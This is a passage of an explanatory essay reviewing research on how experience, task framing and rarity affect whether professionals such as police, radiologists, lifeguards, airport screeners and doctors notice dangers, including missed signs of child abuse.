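Experience could widen what people expect to see. An officer who has found weapons in cars has a reason to look for another one, so a gun in a car is less unexpected than a gorilla in a basketball game. Practice can also make the routine parts of a job easier, which leaves more attention for everything else. But experience could instead narrow the search. People who do the same task thousands of times learn which details matter and stop spending time on the rest, so they could be worse than beginners at noticing a danger among the details they skip.

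### A gun on the dashboard

Daniel Simons and Michael Schlosser, director of the Police Training Institute in Illinois, put 100 trainees and 75 experienced officers through a simulated traffic stop, one at a time. The trainees were about halfway through a 12-week course and had practised vehicle stops for four to eight hours. The officers had patrolled for 12 years on average and were back for a one-day refresher course.

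Schlosser told each participant that they had pulled over a driver for running a stop sign and should decide whether to give him a ticket or a warning. The driver, played by an actor, was polite and apologetic with about half the participants. He was angry with the rest and complained of unfair treatment. A replica pistol lay on the passenger's side of the dashboard, in full view through the driver's window.

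Among the trainees, 58% missed the gun, compared with 33% of the officers. Everyone who noticed it acted on it. Some discussed it with the driver, and others drew their own weapon and ordered him out of the car. Those who missed it usually just finished the stop. Simons then asked them about weapons and drug paraphernalia. There were no drugs in the car, so the drug question would catch anyone inclined to say "yes" to everything, but nobody claimed to have seen any.

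The gap between the groups was 25 percentage points, and with samples of this size the true gap is probably between 10 and 39. The driver's behaviour made little difference. Both groups noticed the gun slightly more often when he was polite, so a tense encounter did not seem to make them more alert, although they all knew the danger wasn't real.

This may not be pure inattentional blindness by the strict criteria described earlier. Police learn to check for weapons, so some participants were probably giving part of their attention to that possibility. If so, the result is more worrying, because they missed a danger their job requires them to watch for.

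### Why the officers did better

Practice is a more likely explanation for the officers' advantage than classroom teaching, because the trainees had just had lessons on vehicle stops and threats. A trainee still has to think about where to stand and what to say next, while an officer does these things almost without thinking. Simons and Schlosser point out that this difference alone could explain the gap, even if officers are no better at searching a car.

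Expectation may also have helped officers notice the gun. Many saw it early, often before asking for the driver's licence, which is consistent with a habit of checking the inside of a car first. However, this was an informal observation, and greater ease with the routine could also explain it.

Selection would mean that people who are bad at noticing had already left the force or moved to desk jobs. The experiment can't rule this out, but it seems unlikely to explain much. Noticing seems to carry over weakly from one task to another, so even a force that dismissed everyone who missed a gun would probably end up with officers only slightly better at noticing the next one.

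The head of the academy watched from a few metres away, so trainees had more reason than visiting officers to treat the stop as an exam and concentrate on correct procedure. Some of the gap between the two groups might therefore disappear on a real street.

Among the officers, years on patrol had almost no correlation with noticing the gun (0.08). With 75 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.30, so long service may still bring a modest benefit, but a large effect of each year on patrol should have shown up. Most of the benefit may come in the first year or two, as the routine starts to take less effort. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning recruits to face the hidden gun either at the academy or after a year on patrol. It would have to include recruits who quit during that year, or selection could again explain the difference.

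### A gorilla in the lung

Radiologists have even more practice at searching than police officers do. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 of them to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous, in five CT scans. A CT scan shows the body as a stack of thin cross-sections that the radiologist scrolls through. In the last scan, five of the 239 cross-sections contained a picture of a gorilla about 48 times the size of an average nodule.

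Twenty of the radiologists (83%) missed the gorilla. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked straight at it, so they, at least, had searched that part of the lung.

The researchers also tested 25 people with no medical training, all of whom missed the gorilla. The radiologists did a little better, but only because four of them saw it, and a split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 20. They were clearly better at finding nodules. Their expertise helped them find what they were looking for much more reliably than it helped them notice anything else.

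In a much larger experiment by Hults and colleagues, 699 anaesthetists and residents (doctors still training in a specialty) worked through five surgical cases online. The chest X-ray in the last case had a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart. Only 34 people, or 4.9%, reported it. Among the fully trained anaesthetists, 5.4% of those with up to five years of experience reported it, compared with 2.7% of those with 16 years or more. Only two people in the most experienced group reported the gorilla, so the decline may be due to chance, but there is no sign that experience helped. Some people may have seen the gorilla without mentioning it, because the survey asked only for comments on the case. Others may have barely looked at the X-ray, which was one document among several.

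It would be more useful to know whether radiologists miss a tumour than whether they miss a gorilla in an X-ray, since the gorilla is harmless and finding one is not part of their work.

### The breast cancer that two thirds missed

In the first experiment of *The invisible breast cancer* (2021), Williams, Carrigan and colleagues asked 50 radiologists to click on every lung nodule of at least 3 millimetres in a series of chest scans. Half were still in training, and the others had 21 years of experience on average. The final scan came from a real patient who had lung nodules, swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 centimetres across. The researchers chose it because the lymph nodes and the tumour were easy to see for anyone looking for them.

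After that scan, the radiologists answered increasingly specific questions, from whether the case had seemed different to whether it had shown signs of breast cancer and swollen lymph nodes. Even when asked directly, 33 of the 50 (66%) said they had seen no sign of breast cancer, and 15 said they had seen no sign of swollen nodes. Two of those who did report the cancer had just said they had noticed no other medically relevant findings. If the direct question prompted those two to report it, 35 radiologists (70%) had missed the tumour.

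Experience did not predict which radiologists would miss the tumour. Those who noticed it had worked for an average of 12.8 years since medical school, and those who missed it for 12.1. The two groups were also about equally good at finding nodules. The sample was too small to exclude an average difference of several years in either direction, but the result gives no reason to think a hospital could prevent such misses by giving scans to its most senior radiologist.

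The locations of the two abnormalities may explain the misses. The swollen lymph nodes were inside the chest wall, near the lungs, and the much larger tumour was outside it. Someone who has learned to search for lung nodules efficiently has little reason to look there. The radiologists who missed the tumour looked at it for half a second on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who noticed it. It's hard to say whether looking longer helped them notice it, though, since people look longer at something once they have noticed it.

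Williams and colleagues then showed the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists. This time they asked the radiologists to pick any abnormalities present from a list that included lung nodules, a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes.

| | Told to mark lung nodules | Given a list of possible abnormalities |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50 | 30 |
| Missed the breast tumour | 66% | 3% |
| Missed the swollen lymph nodes | 30% | 10% |

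The tumour was visible, so most of the first group must have missed it because their task was narrow. But the groups differed in more than how open their instructions were. The second group's list named a breast mass, so they knew to check for one. They also worked online and saw only two scans, while the first group had already spent several scans only clicking on nodules. A radiologist told only to report anything important might well do worse than the second group, though probably better than the first.

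A list may also make people too ready to tick items. Nobody in the second group reported a breast mass or swollen nodes in the normal scan, but 14 of the 30 ticked pneumonia, which the researchers did not describe among the abnormalities in the patient's scan.

Another experiment by Williams's team, summarised by Hults and colleagues, suggests that telling people what to focus on need not do much harm if they know that other findings count. Radiologists looked at abdominal scans and could report anything that concerned them. Some believed that the patients were going to donate a liver, and others a kidney. They searched that organ more thoroughly but found abnormalities in the other about as often. They did poorly with both, finding 44% of the abnormalities overall. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result fits the idea that the radiologists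 in the nodule experiment missed the tumour because their only instruction was to mark nodules.

### A stray sentence in a medical report

Doctors can also miss things in a radiologist's written report. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 physicians four typed radiology reports and three minutes for each. The physicians had to describe any abnormalities, rate how serious they were and say what should happen next. The researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence in the middle of one report, between two sentences about the patient's bones.

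Forty-six of the physicians got a normal result from an eye examination: "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light." Ten of them (21.7%) marked it. The other 44 got a line from the television series *Doctor Who* that warned them not to blink, and 33 (75%) marked it. Several wrote comments such as "What??" beside it.

The researchers asked for abnormalities, and normal pupils are not an abnormality. A physician could have noticed the sentence about the eyes, taken it for a harmless slip and moved on, so 21.7% is best read as a minimum for how many noticed it. The quotation was strange enough to be worth a comment even though it had nothing to do with the task. The gap of 53 points therefore reflects both what people noticed and what they thought worth marking. Some physicians may still have overlooked the eye result because it sounded like medicine. Radiology reports contain many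 normal findings, and doctors probably learn to skim them, which would be a case of experience narrowing the search.

The inserted sentence posed no direct danger to the patient. In a real hospital it might mean that someone had pasted in text from another patient's record, which could be serious, but only one of the 90 physicians mentioned contacting the radiology department. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how doctors handle out-of-place text than of whether they would overlook a written sign of danger.

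Senior doctors marked the inserted sentence more often than residents did (61% against 43%). Kates and colleagues report this as no difference because the gap was not statistically significant. But the study included only 28 senior doctors, and its data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage for them to an advantage of nearly 40 percentage points, so it cannot show that experience makes no difference to reading.

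### Fingerprint experts who missed more than beginners

The best evidence that experience can narrow a search comes from fingerprint analysts, who judge whether two prints came from the same finger. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) compared 40 analysts with 40 novices, mostly young adults from a university. Everyone judged six pairs of prints, and one print in the last pair had a gorilla in it.

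Half the participants examined a fingerprint with a gorilla one centimetre high near the edge. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it. The other half examined a fingerprint with a gorilla that covered nearly the whole print and looked like a patch of thickened ridges. Nine of 20 novices noticed this gorilla, but only two of 20 analysts did.

A finger leaves thicker ridges when it presses harder, so ridge thickness is little help in identifying whose finger it was. Analysts learn to ignore it. This habit helped them in the task itself, where they were right 93% of the time and the novices 69%. They also spent about twice as long on the last pair, so hurrying does not explain why they missed the gorilla.

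The result is only suggestive, because the difference between the groups is no longer significant if the count leaves out people who mentioned the gorilla only in response to follow-up questions, not while comparing the prints. The analysts were also about 20 years older on average, and some experiments have found more inattentional blindness in older people. But age alone would not easily explain why the analysts did at least as well as the novices with the small gorilla. Robson and Tangen regard the misses as a sign of skill, which seems fair when the missed object is irrelevant to the task, as the gorilla was. The same habit would be dangerous if a sign of harm looked like something that experts had good reason to ignore.

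### Lifeguards and drowning swimmers

A lifeguard's main task is to look for a particular harm. In *The effect of lifeguard experience upon the detection of drowning victims*, Laxton and Crundall (2017) showed 45 short videos of a swimming pool to 30 lifeguards and 30 other people. In 30 of the videos, a swimmer acted out a drowning, either struggling and splashing or going still and floating face down. Viewers had to press a key as soon as they saw someone who needed help.

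The researchers left out six of the drowning videos because many people had responded before the drowning began. In the rest, lifeguards detected more drownings and responded nearly a second faster. They also raised fewer false alarms in the videos without a drowning. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group averages.

| | Lifeguards | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Drownings detected | 94.8% | 81.6% |
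| False alarms when nobody drowned | 19.8% | 37.3% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.39 | −0.29 |

Lifeguards raised fewer false alarms because they were much better at telling drowning from ordinary swimming. Laxton and Crundall thought that lifeguards might also need more evidence before they respond, because a lifeguard who has jumped in to rescue one swimmer can no longer watch the others, but the lifeguards' calculated criterion for responding was, if anything, slightly lower. The calculated values are only rough, since a correct response had to fall within the 11 seconds or so that a drowning lasted, while a false alarm could come at any point in a video.

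Laxton, Guest and colleagues report that later research found the same advantage in footage of real incidents in crowded pools. Lifeguards probably recognise trouble sooner once they are looking at it, rather than scanning the water better. In *Visual search for drowning swimmers* (Laxton, Crundall and colleagues, 2020), they again responded faster than other people, but their eye movements were no different. If so, their experience would help mainly with the third of the four steps from a sign of harm to a report.

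People can learn part of this skill quickly. Laxton and Crundall describe an experiment in which experienced lifeguards watched 54% of the critical events in a set of videos, while people with a few minutes of instruction watched 49%, a difference that chance could explain. Even lifeguards do better when they know where to expect trouble. In another experiment, lifeguards looking for a disappearing swimmer in an animated beach scene found the swimmer 29% of the time if they knew where there was a dangerous current and 16% of the time if they did not.

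Lifeguards do much worse at work. Laxton and Crundall cite more than 500 tests in which researchers put a manikin at the bottom of a pool without telling the lifeguards on duty. Only 43% of the lifeguards spotted it within 30 seconds, and 14% had not spotted it after three minutes. Many lifeguards learn a rule that gives them ten seconds to scan their area and 20 more to reach a swimmer in trouble, but more than 90% failed to spot the manikin in the first ten seconds. The tests are not directly comparable with the videos, because a motionless shape under water is harder to see than a person struggling on the surface. Drownings were also far more common in the videos. Two thirds of them contained one, whereas a lifeguard can work for months without seeing one. Smith, Obine and colleagues (2025) note in *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards* that people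 still drown in areas that trained lifeguards are watching.

### How long the advantage lasts

Lifeguards may also have to watch the water for up to an hour without a break. Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, had 108 working lifeguards watch 32 animated swimmers for 60 minutes. Every five minutes, one swimmer sank over 30 seconds, for a total of 11 drownings.

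The 20 lifeguards with more than 100 months of experience detected more of the drownings than the 41 with a year or less, by about 44 percentage points. The most experienced group's performance did not drop significantly until the seventh drowning, 35 minutes in. Lifeguards with one to about eight years of experience were already doing worse at the second, after ten minutes. The newest lifeguards did poorly from the start and detected none of the drownings after the fifth.

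These differences are very large, but Sharpe and Smith did not record false alarms, so some of the decline could be growing caution, and some of the experienced group's advantage could be a greater readiness to respond. Also, people who find it easy to concentrate for an hour may be more likely to stay in the job for eight years. Training does seem to account for part of the skill, however. In a separate experiment, practice at detecting drownings improved lifeguards' performance, while working-memory exercises made no measurable difference. Yet only six of the 214 pages in the British training manual that Laxton and Crundall looked at covered scanning and observation.

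### When experience helps

Ekelund and colleagues combined 14 comparisons of more and less experienced people doing tasks from the experts' own fields, with 1,153 participants in total. The results vary, as the comparisons below from that analysis show.

| More and less experienced groups | What they could notice | More experienced | Less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers and trainees | Gun on the dashboard | 67% | 42% |
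| Paramedics with special driver training and ordinary drivers | Pedestrian standing near the road | 55% | 42% |
| | Rubbish bin near the road | 0% | 19% |
| People with advanced and with basic or no resuscitation training | Disconnected oxygen supply | 30% | 20% |
| Soldiers who monitor security cameras and members of the public | Woman leaving a suspicious parcel | 40% | 50% |
| Anaesthetists and medical students | Patient's head moving, or a leaking catheter | 32% | 61% |
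| Nurses with more and less than two years on a ward | Signs that a patient was deteriorating | 48% | 84% |

The drivers are the most instructive case, because the same training seems to have made paramedics better at noticing some things and worse at noticing others. They noticed the pedestrian somewhat more often than ordinary drivers did, though this could be chance, and none of the 32 paramedics noticed the bin. They had apparently learned to ignore things that were unlikely to run into the road. It is harder to explain why experienced nurses and anaesthetists missed things that mattered to the patient more often than beginners did. The groups were small, with only 40 nurses in all, but a 36-point difference among the nurses is hard to dismiss.

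Across all 14 comparisons, the odds that an expert noticed the unexpected thing were 1.33 times the odds for a novice. If 38% of novices notice something, as in the combined data, about 45% of experts would notice it. The true average odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78, a small disadvantage for experts, to 2.28, a larger benefit. The overall miss rates of experts and novices differ by six percentage points, or by three without the police study.

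But the results vary too much for the average to be a useful guide to any one profession. By the analysis's estimate, the odds ratio in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.26 to 6.76. If 38% of novices notice a danger, the share of experts who notice it could range from 14% to 81%.

Ekelund and colleagues found no sign that experts do best when the unexpected thing belongs to their field, although one would expect this. Experts' advantage was, if anything, larger for irrelevant things such as gorillas, but the comparison is very imprecise because there were so few experiments. They suggest that experience frees attention only once a task has become nearly automatic. Searching a scan never gets that easy, since even the radiologists in the gorilla experiment found only 55% of the nodules.

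Experience most clearly helps people find a danger they are already looking for. Lifeguards detect more drownings, and radiologists find more nodules, than untrained people do. Experience can also help people notice a danger outside their immediate task if the routine has become easy and the job has taught them to check for that danger, as may have happened with the police officers. It does little to help them notice something outside the area they are searching, like the breast tumour, and it can make them more likely to miss a warning sign that looks like something they have learned to disregard.

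Changing the task can matter far more than years of practice. In the combined data, experts missed the unexpected thing six percentage points less often than novices. Radiologists given a list that mentioned a breast mass missed the tumour 63 percentage points less often than those who were marking nodules. These figures come from different kinds of experiment, and the list named the abnormality being tested. Still, a hospital that wants radiologists to notice breast tumours in lung scans would probably gain more by asking them to check for such tumours than by waiting for them to become more experienced.

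## How rare and slowly growing harms are judged

Many people whose job is to find something dangerous rarely find it. Only about one screening mammogram in 200 shows cancer, for example. People are more likely to miss a danger they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In other experiments, however, when threats and wrongdoing became rare, people began to see them in cases they had earlier judged harmless. The difference seems to depend largely on what people learn about their own mistakes. Harm that grows in small steps is also hard to judge, because each step looks much like the one before.

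### Rare targets in simulated luggage

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, 16% when one bag in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They knew what they were looking for, so these misses were not inattentional blindness.

Airport screeners show the same effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested 125 newly trained American screeners as part of their final evaluation. They checked three sets of simulated bags in which at most 5% held a threat, then a set in which half did, and then another set with few threats. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when threats were common. They also did better in the last set than in the first three, so seeing frequent threats may have helped for a while, although practice could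 explain some of this.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that screeners at real checkpoints have missed up to 95% of targets. That figure does not show how much rarity contributed, because a real weapon may also be well hidden.

Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe provided better evidence from the workplace. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same hundred cases in a separate session, they missed 12%. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but the radiologists may have looked harder in a session they knew was a test. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* gives the researchers' estimate that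 rarity might account for about half of the cancers radiologists miss in screening.

Some dangers are much rarer than 1%. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied them with data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players check luggage for 78 illegal items. The data covered millions of searches, far more than a laboratory could run. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Thirty items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found these only 27% of the time. Players may also have missed these items because they had had little chance to learn what they looked like.

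A particular sign of harm can be much rarer than the harm itself. About 0.5% of screening mammograms show cancer, but fewer than 0.05% show one specific sign of it, distortion in the pattern of the breast tissue. Similarly, someone who reviews abuse reports and sees several genuine cases a day could still be poor at spotting an unusual kind.

### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Rarity seems to make people's criterion stricter, so they need more evidence before they call something a target. A screener may therefore look at a knife and decide that it is something else. Rarity also seems to make people give up sooner on images in which they have found nothing, so a screener may miss a knife because they never looked at it.

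A simpler explanation, that people get used to answering "no" and start to answer too fast, doesn't seem to fit the evidence. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert tested it by putting a target in 98% of the bags. If people rush whichever answer they give most often, they should have rushed their "yes" answers. According to the summary of the study reprinted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), they didn't, but they raised more false alarms and took much longer over the rare bags that held no target. This suggests that people adjust both their criterion and the length of their search to how common targets are.

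Eye tracking also supports the idea of a shorter search. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. But a shorter search cannot explain every miss, because people also miss rare targets in moving displays that they watch continuously and have no reason to stop searching. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* attributes these misses to people needing an object to resemble the target more closely before they respond to it.

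The evidence for a stricter criterion is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, people's criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare than when about half of the cases contained one. Their sensitivity did not reliably change, and professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when researchers leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons they identified.

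The table applies the miss rates from the 2005 experiment to 1,000 bags. People raised hardly any false alarms in that experiment, but more in later experiments with more complex images. The table therefore uses an assumed false-alarm rate of 10% when half of the bags contain a target. The 1.3% in the last column comes from the formula for d′, assuming that sensitivity stays the same and only the criterion changes.

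| | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence, same criterion | 1% prevalence, stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bags with a target | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 7% | 7% | 30% |
| Targets missed | 35 | 0.7 | 3 |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 1.3% |
| False alarms | 50 | 99 | 13 |
| All mistakes | 85 | about 100 | 16 |

With ten targets in 1,000 bags, a screener who kept the old criterion would find about nine targets and raise 99 false alarms. The stricter criterion prevents most of those false alarms but raises the number of missed targets from about one to three. A screener who only wanted to minimize mistakes would need an even stricter criterion and, by the same formulas, would miss six of the ten targets and make about seven mistakes in all.

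The low-prevalence effect is therefore a sensible adjustment if all mistakes are equally bad. In this example, the screener avoids nearly 40 false alarms for each extra target missed. If missing a bomb is more than 40 times as bad as opening a harmless bag, the stricter criterion does more harm than good.

The shift is hard to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and others tried, such as having two people search together and making people answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, but these also led to more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) also calls the effect stubborn. According to Scientific American, telling oneself that the search is important does not seem to help much either.

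### When milder cases begin to count

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people are more ready to call something a threat or a wrong when threats and wrongs are rare. Rarity therefore doesn't always make people stricter about what counts as a target.

In one experiment, 48 students looked at computer-generated faces and judged whether each person was a threat. The faces ranged from harmless to menacing, according to other people's ratings, and each student made 800 judgements. For half of the students, the share of faces from the menacing half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier called harmless. For the other students, the share stayed at 50% and their judgements did not change.

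In another experiment, 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for research on adult volunteers. Some proposals were clearly ethical, such as asking volunteers to list the cities they would most like to visit, and some were clearly unethical, such as asking them to lick frozen human faeces. Others were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would make them itch. When the unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

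Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. They tested how persistent it is by showing people dots that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the purplish dots blue, even after a warning that there would be fewer blue ones. They still did so when the researchers asked them to be consistent and promised $10 to each of the five most consistent people. The request alone did not reduce the effect, but when the money was also offered, the estimated effect was about 30% smaller than among people given neither, so the money may have helped a little.

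These judgements have no objectively correct answer, so the researchers could not calculate sensitivity or the criterion in the usual way. Rejecting the itching-plant proposal, for example, is not obviously a mistake. The experiment shows that people's standard moved, but not whether the earlier or the later standard was better. Still, it is a problem if an ethics board rejects a proposal in June that it would have approved in January, only because of the other proposals it has read.

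### Why feedback matters

In many of the luggage experiments, people learned after each answer whether they were right, but in Levari's experiments they did not. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) tested whether this difference could explain the opposite results.

People judged the colour of dots both with and without feedback. Each time, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, but only a tenth of the next 400 did. Once blue dots became rare, the 51 people in the analysis called fewer dots blue when they had feedback and more when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

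Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with and without feedback keep track of different things. Take the observer in the table, who misses 7% of targets and raises false alarms in 10% of other cases. Suppose that the share of cases with a target falls from a half to a tenth:

- Without feedback, this person can notice only their own answers. Their share of "yes" answers falls from 52% to 18%. They may suspect that they have become too strict and start to say "yes" more often.
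- With feedback, they can also notice their mistakes. The share of mistakes that are false alarms rises from 59% to 93%, so they start to say "yes" less often.

Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. The 106 people who received feedback missed the T more often when it appeared in 20% of the displays than when it appeared in 80%. The 98 who received no feedback did not reliably miss it more often at 20%, but they more often reported a T that wasn't there.

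In more realistic tasks, removing the feedback has usually had less effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people looked for hazards on the road or, in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, for immature blood cells. People became stricter when they had feedback, but did not reliably become stricter or looser without it. In the blood cell task, this held for both experts and novices.

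Feedback after each answer is also not necessary for the low-prevalence effect. The new airport screeners had none while threats were rare, and radiologists seldom learn immediately whether they were right, yet both groups missed more targets when targets were rare. Perhaps feedback matters mainly because it teaches people how rare the targets are, which these professionals already knew. Another experiment by Lyu and colleagues, in which 48 people judged rounded and bumpy shapes, fits this explanation. People who began without feedback counted more doubtful shapes as targets once targets became rare, while those who had already done the task with feedback stayed strict after the feedback stopped. But knowing that targets are becoming rarer can't be enough, because people's standards still shifted after Levari's warning about the blue dots.

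Most real feedback is one-sided. Screeners soon learn when they have opened a harmless bag, but they may never learn that they let a knife through. If people adjust to the mistakes they know about, this should make them less willing to report a threat. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on mammograms in which the reverse happened. Feedback exaggerated how many cancers people had missed, and they became too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare.

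The two effects can also occur together. A person reviewing complaints might stop reading a long file before reaching a serious threat, but count a rude remark on the first page as abuse because they have seen nothing worse all week.

### Misconduct that grows in small steps

Levari's team also ran the dot experiment in reverse, with 22 people. Those who saw blue dots become more common began to call fewer of the ambiguous dots blue, while those who saw no change in how common blue dots were judged them as before. If the same thing happens with wrongdoing, people who see more and more of it will stop objecting to the milder kinds. But the researchers did not run the reverse experiment with faces or research proposals.

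Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, studied how people judge someone whose conduct gets worse. Participants acted as watchdogs meant to catch cheating. According to Reliable Plant's *Study*, the four experiments involved 330 people, who saw pictures of jars of pennies with estimates of how much money was inside. Some estimates changed gradually and others abruptly. The watchdogs were less likely to criticise behaviour that worsened gradually than behaviour that worsened all at once.

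The watchdogs may not have noticed the change because each estimate was close to the last, or they may have noticed but found it awkward to object to an estimate after approving one that was only slightly lower. Gino described a similar problem in organisations, where people who realise that something is wrong may keep quiet because they failed to report it earlier. An experimenter could help separate the two explanations by asking the watchdogs for their own estimates of the last few jars. If these were accurate, the watchdogs probably knew that the figures they had approved were too high.

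The evidence for this effect is weak. As of late 2026, no independent team seems to have published a direct replication. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* describes related research on how people come to excuse their own misconduct, not on how they judge other people's.

There is also a question about the 2009 paper's data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in papers other than this one, which she denies. The 2009 paper has a page on Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint work. Until someone repeats its experiments, the dot experiments are safer evidence that people's standards can slip as something becomes more common, though their participants judged dots rather than misconduct.

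The idea is still plausible for harms that people judge by comparison with what came just before. Suppose a carer steals £5 from an elderly man in the first week, and each week takes £5 more than the week before. By week 20 the carer is taking £100 a week and has stolen £1,050, but no week looks very different from the last. A relative who compares each week's spending with the week before could easily miss the theft, but would have a much better chance of noticing it by comparing each week with what the man spent before the carer arrived.

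A fixed point of comparison may not be enough when the judgement is less clear-cut than one about a sum of money. Lyu and colleagues also tested whether seeing examples of the target would stop people's standards from shifting, and it did not.

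## How well professionals recognise abuse

A doctor who finds a bruise on a baby's ear has noticed the sign, unlike the people who missed the gorilla, but still has to work out what it means. Babies bruise for many reasons, and the parent may say the baby rolled onto a toy. If the parent is lying, the doctor has to doubt a plausible story from someone who seems worried about the child. The police officers in the simulated traffic stop had an easier job once they had seen the gun, because a gun needs little interpretation and the driver offered no innocent explanation for it.

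Abused children are often brought to hospital for reasons other than an injury. In *Validation of a Clinical Decision Rule to Predict Abuse in Young Children*, Pierce, Kaczor and colleagues (2021) studied 410 abused children under four with bruises at five American emergency departments. Only 23% came because of an injury, while 30% came with a medical complaint and 47% came for a child abuse evaluation because someone already suspected abuse.

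Doctors can also overlook the sign itself. In *Curiosity and critical thinking*, Deye reviewed 18 cases in which doctors recognised physical abuse late. Some gave too little attention to the skin or to bleeding in the whites of the eyes. Others accepted an inadequate explanation, or did not question a child who was old enough to talk.

### Head injuries, fractures and earlier bruises

Abusive head trauma is injury to a child's head from violent shaking or deliberate impact. According to *Abusive head trauma*, a 2026 consensus statement, it affects 25 to 35 of every 100,000 American infants under one, and about a quarter of victims die. A baby with a milder injury may only vomit or cry more than usual, which looks like a stomach bug.

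Carole Jenny and colleagues (1999) reviewed the records of 173 children under three with abusive head trauma. Doctors had seen 54 of them (31%) after the injury without recognising it, and took a week on average to reach the right diagnosis. Fifteen of the 54 were injured again after the missed diagnosis. Five of the 54 died, and Jenny's team judged that earlier recognition might have saved four of them.

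Doctors missed the injury more often in very young infants, children whose parents lived together, and children without seizures or breathing trouble. They also missed it in about 37% of white children, compared with 19% of minority children. Perhaps they were too slow to suspect white families, too quick to suspect minority families, or both. The review can't show which, because it included no children whose injuries were accidental. If doctors suspected minority families more readily, they would have missed less abuse in those families but also accused more innocent parents.

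Letson, Cooper and colleagues (2016), in *Prior opportunities to identify abuse in children with abusive head trauma*, studied 232 children treated at four hospitals between 2009 and 2011. They found that 31% had at least one "prior opportunity", meaning an earlier visit to a doctor or contact with child protective services in which the symptoms or the referral could have fitted abuse and the professional accepted another explanation. If only medical visits count, the figure is 25%. Jenny's figure was also 31%, but it measured something different, so the match doesn't show that doctors had failed to improve. This time, the children with and without a prior opportunity did not differ by race, age or type of insurance.

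Simpson reports in *Missed opportunities to detect head trauma among professionals* that 49% of the missed medical opportunities occurred in emergency departments and 35% in primary care. Fifteen percent of the children with a missed medical opportunity had three or more.

Doctors can also believe a false story about a broken bone. Ravichandiran and colleagues (2010) reviewed 258 children under three with fractures from abuse. Doctors had seen 54 of them (21%) at least once without identifying the abuse. Half of these 54 children waited about a week or more for the correct diagnosis, and one waited 160 days. Doctors were more likely to miss the abuse in boys, in children with a broken arm or leg, and in children who first went to a primary care practice or a general emergency department instead of a paediatric one. Toddlers often break an arm or leg by accident, so a story about a fall is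 easy to believe.

Some abused infants have a minor injury first, which researchers call a sentinel injury. Lynn Sheets and colleagues (2013) looked for earlier suspicious injuries in the records of 401 infants whom a hospital had evaluated for abuse. They found such injuries in 27.5% of the 200 infants who had definitely been abused, 8% of the 100 doubtful cases, and none of the 101 infants who had not been abused. According to eNews Park Forest, 80% of the abused infants with an earlier injury had a bruise, 11% an injury inside the mouth and 7% a fracture.

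According to HealthDay's *Sentinel Injuries Are Common in Infants Who Are Abused*, a medical professional knew about the earlier injury in 41.9% of cases. If that share applies to the definitely abused infants, about 12% of them had an earlier injury that a professional knew about and could have acted on. In most cases no professional knew, so better recognition by doctors could have helped only if someone had brought the baby in.

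### How hindsight shapes the figures

These reviews look back at the earlier medical visits of children whom doctors later identified as abused. A reviewer who knows that a baby had a brain injury may see an earlier visit for vomiting as a warning sign when no doctor would have done so at the time.

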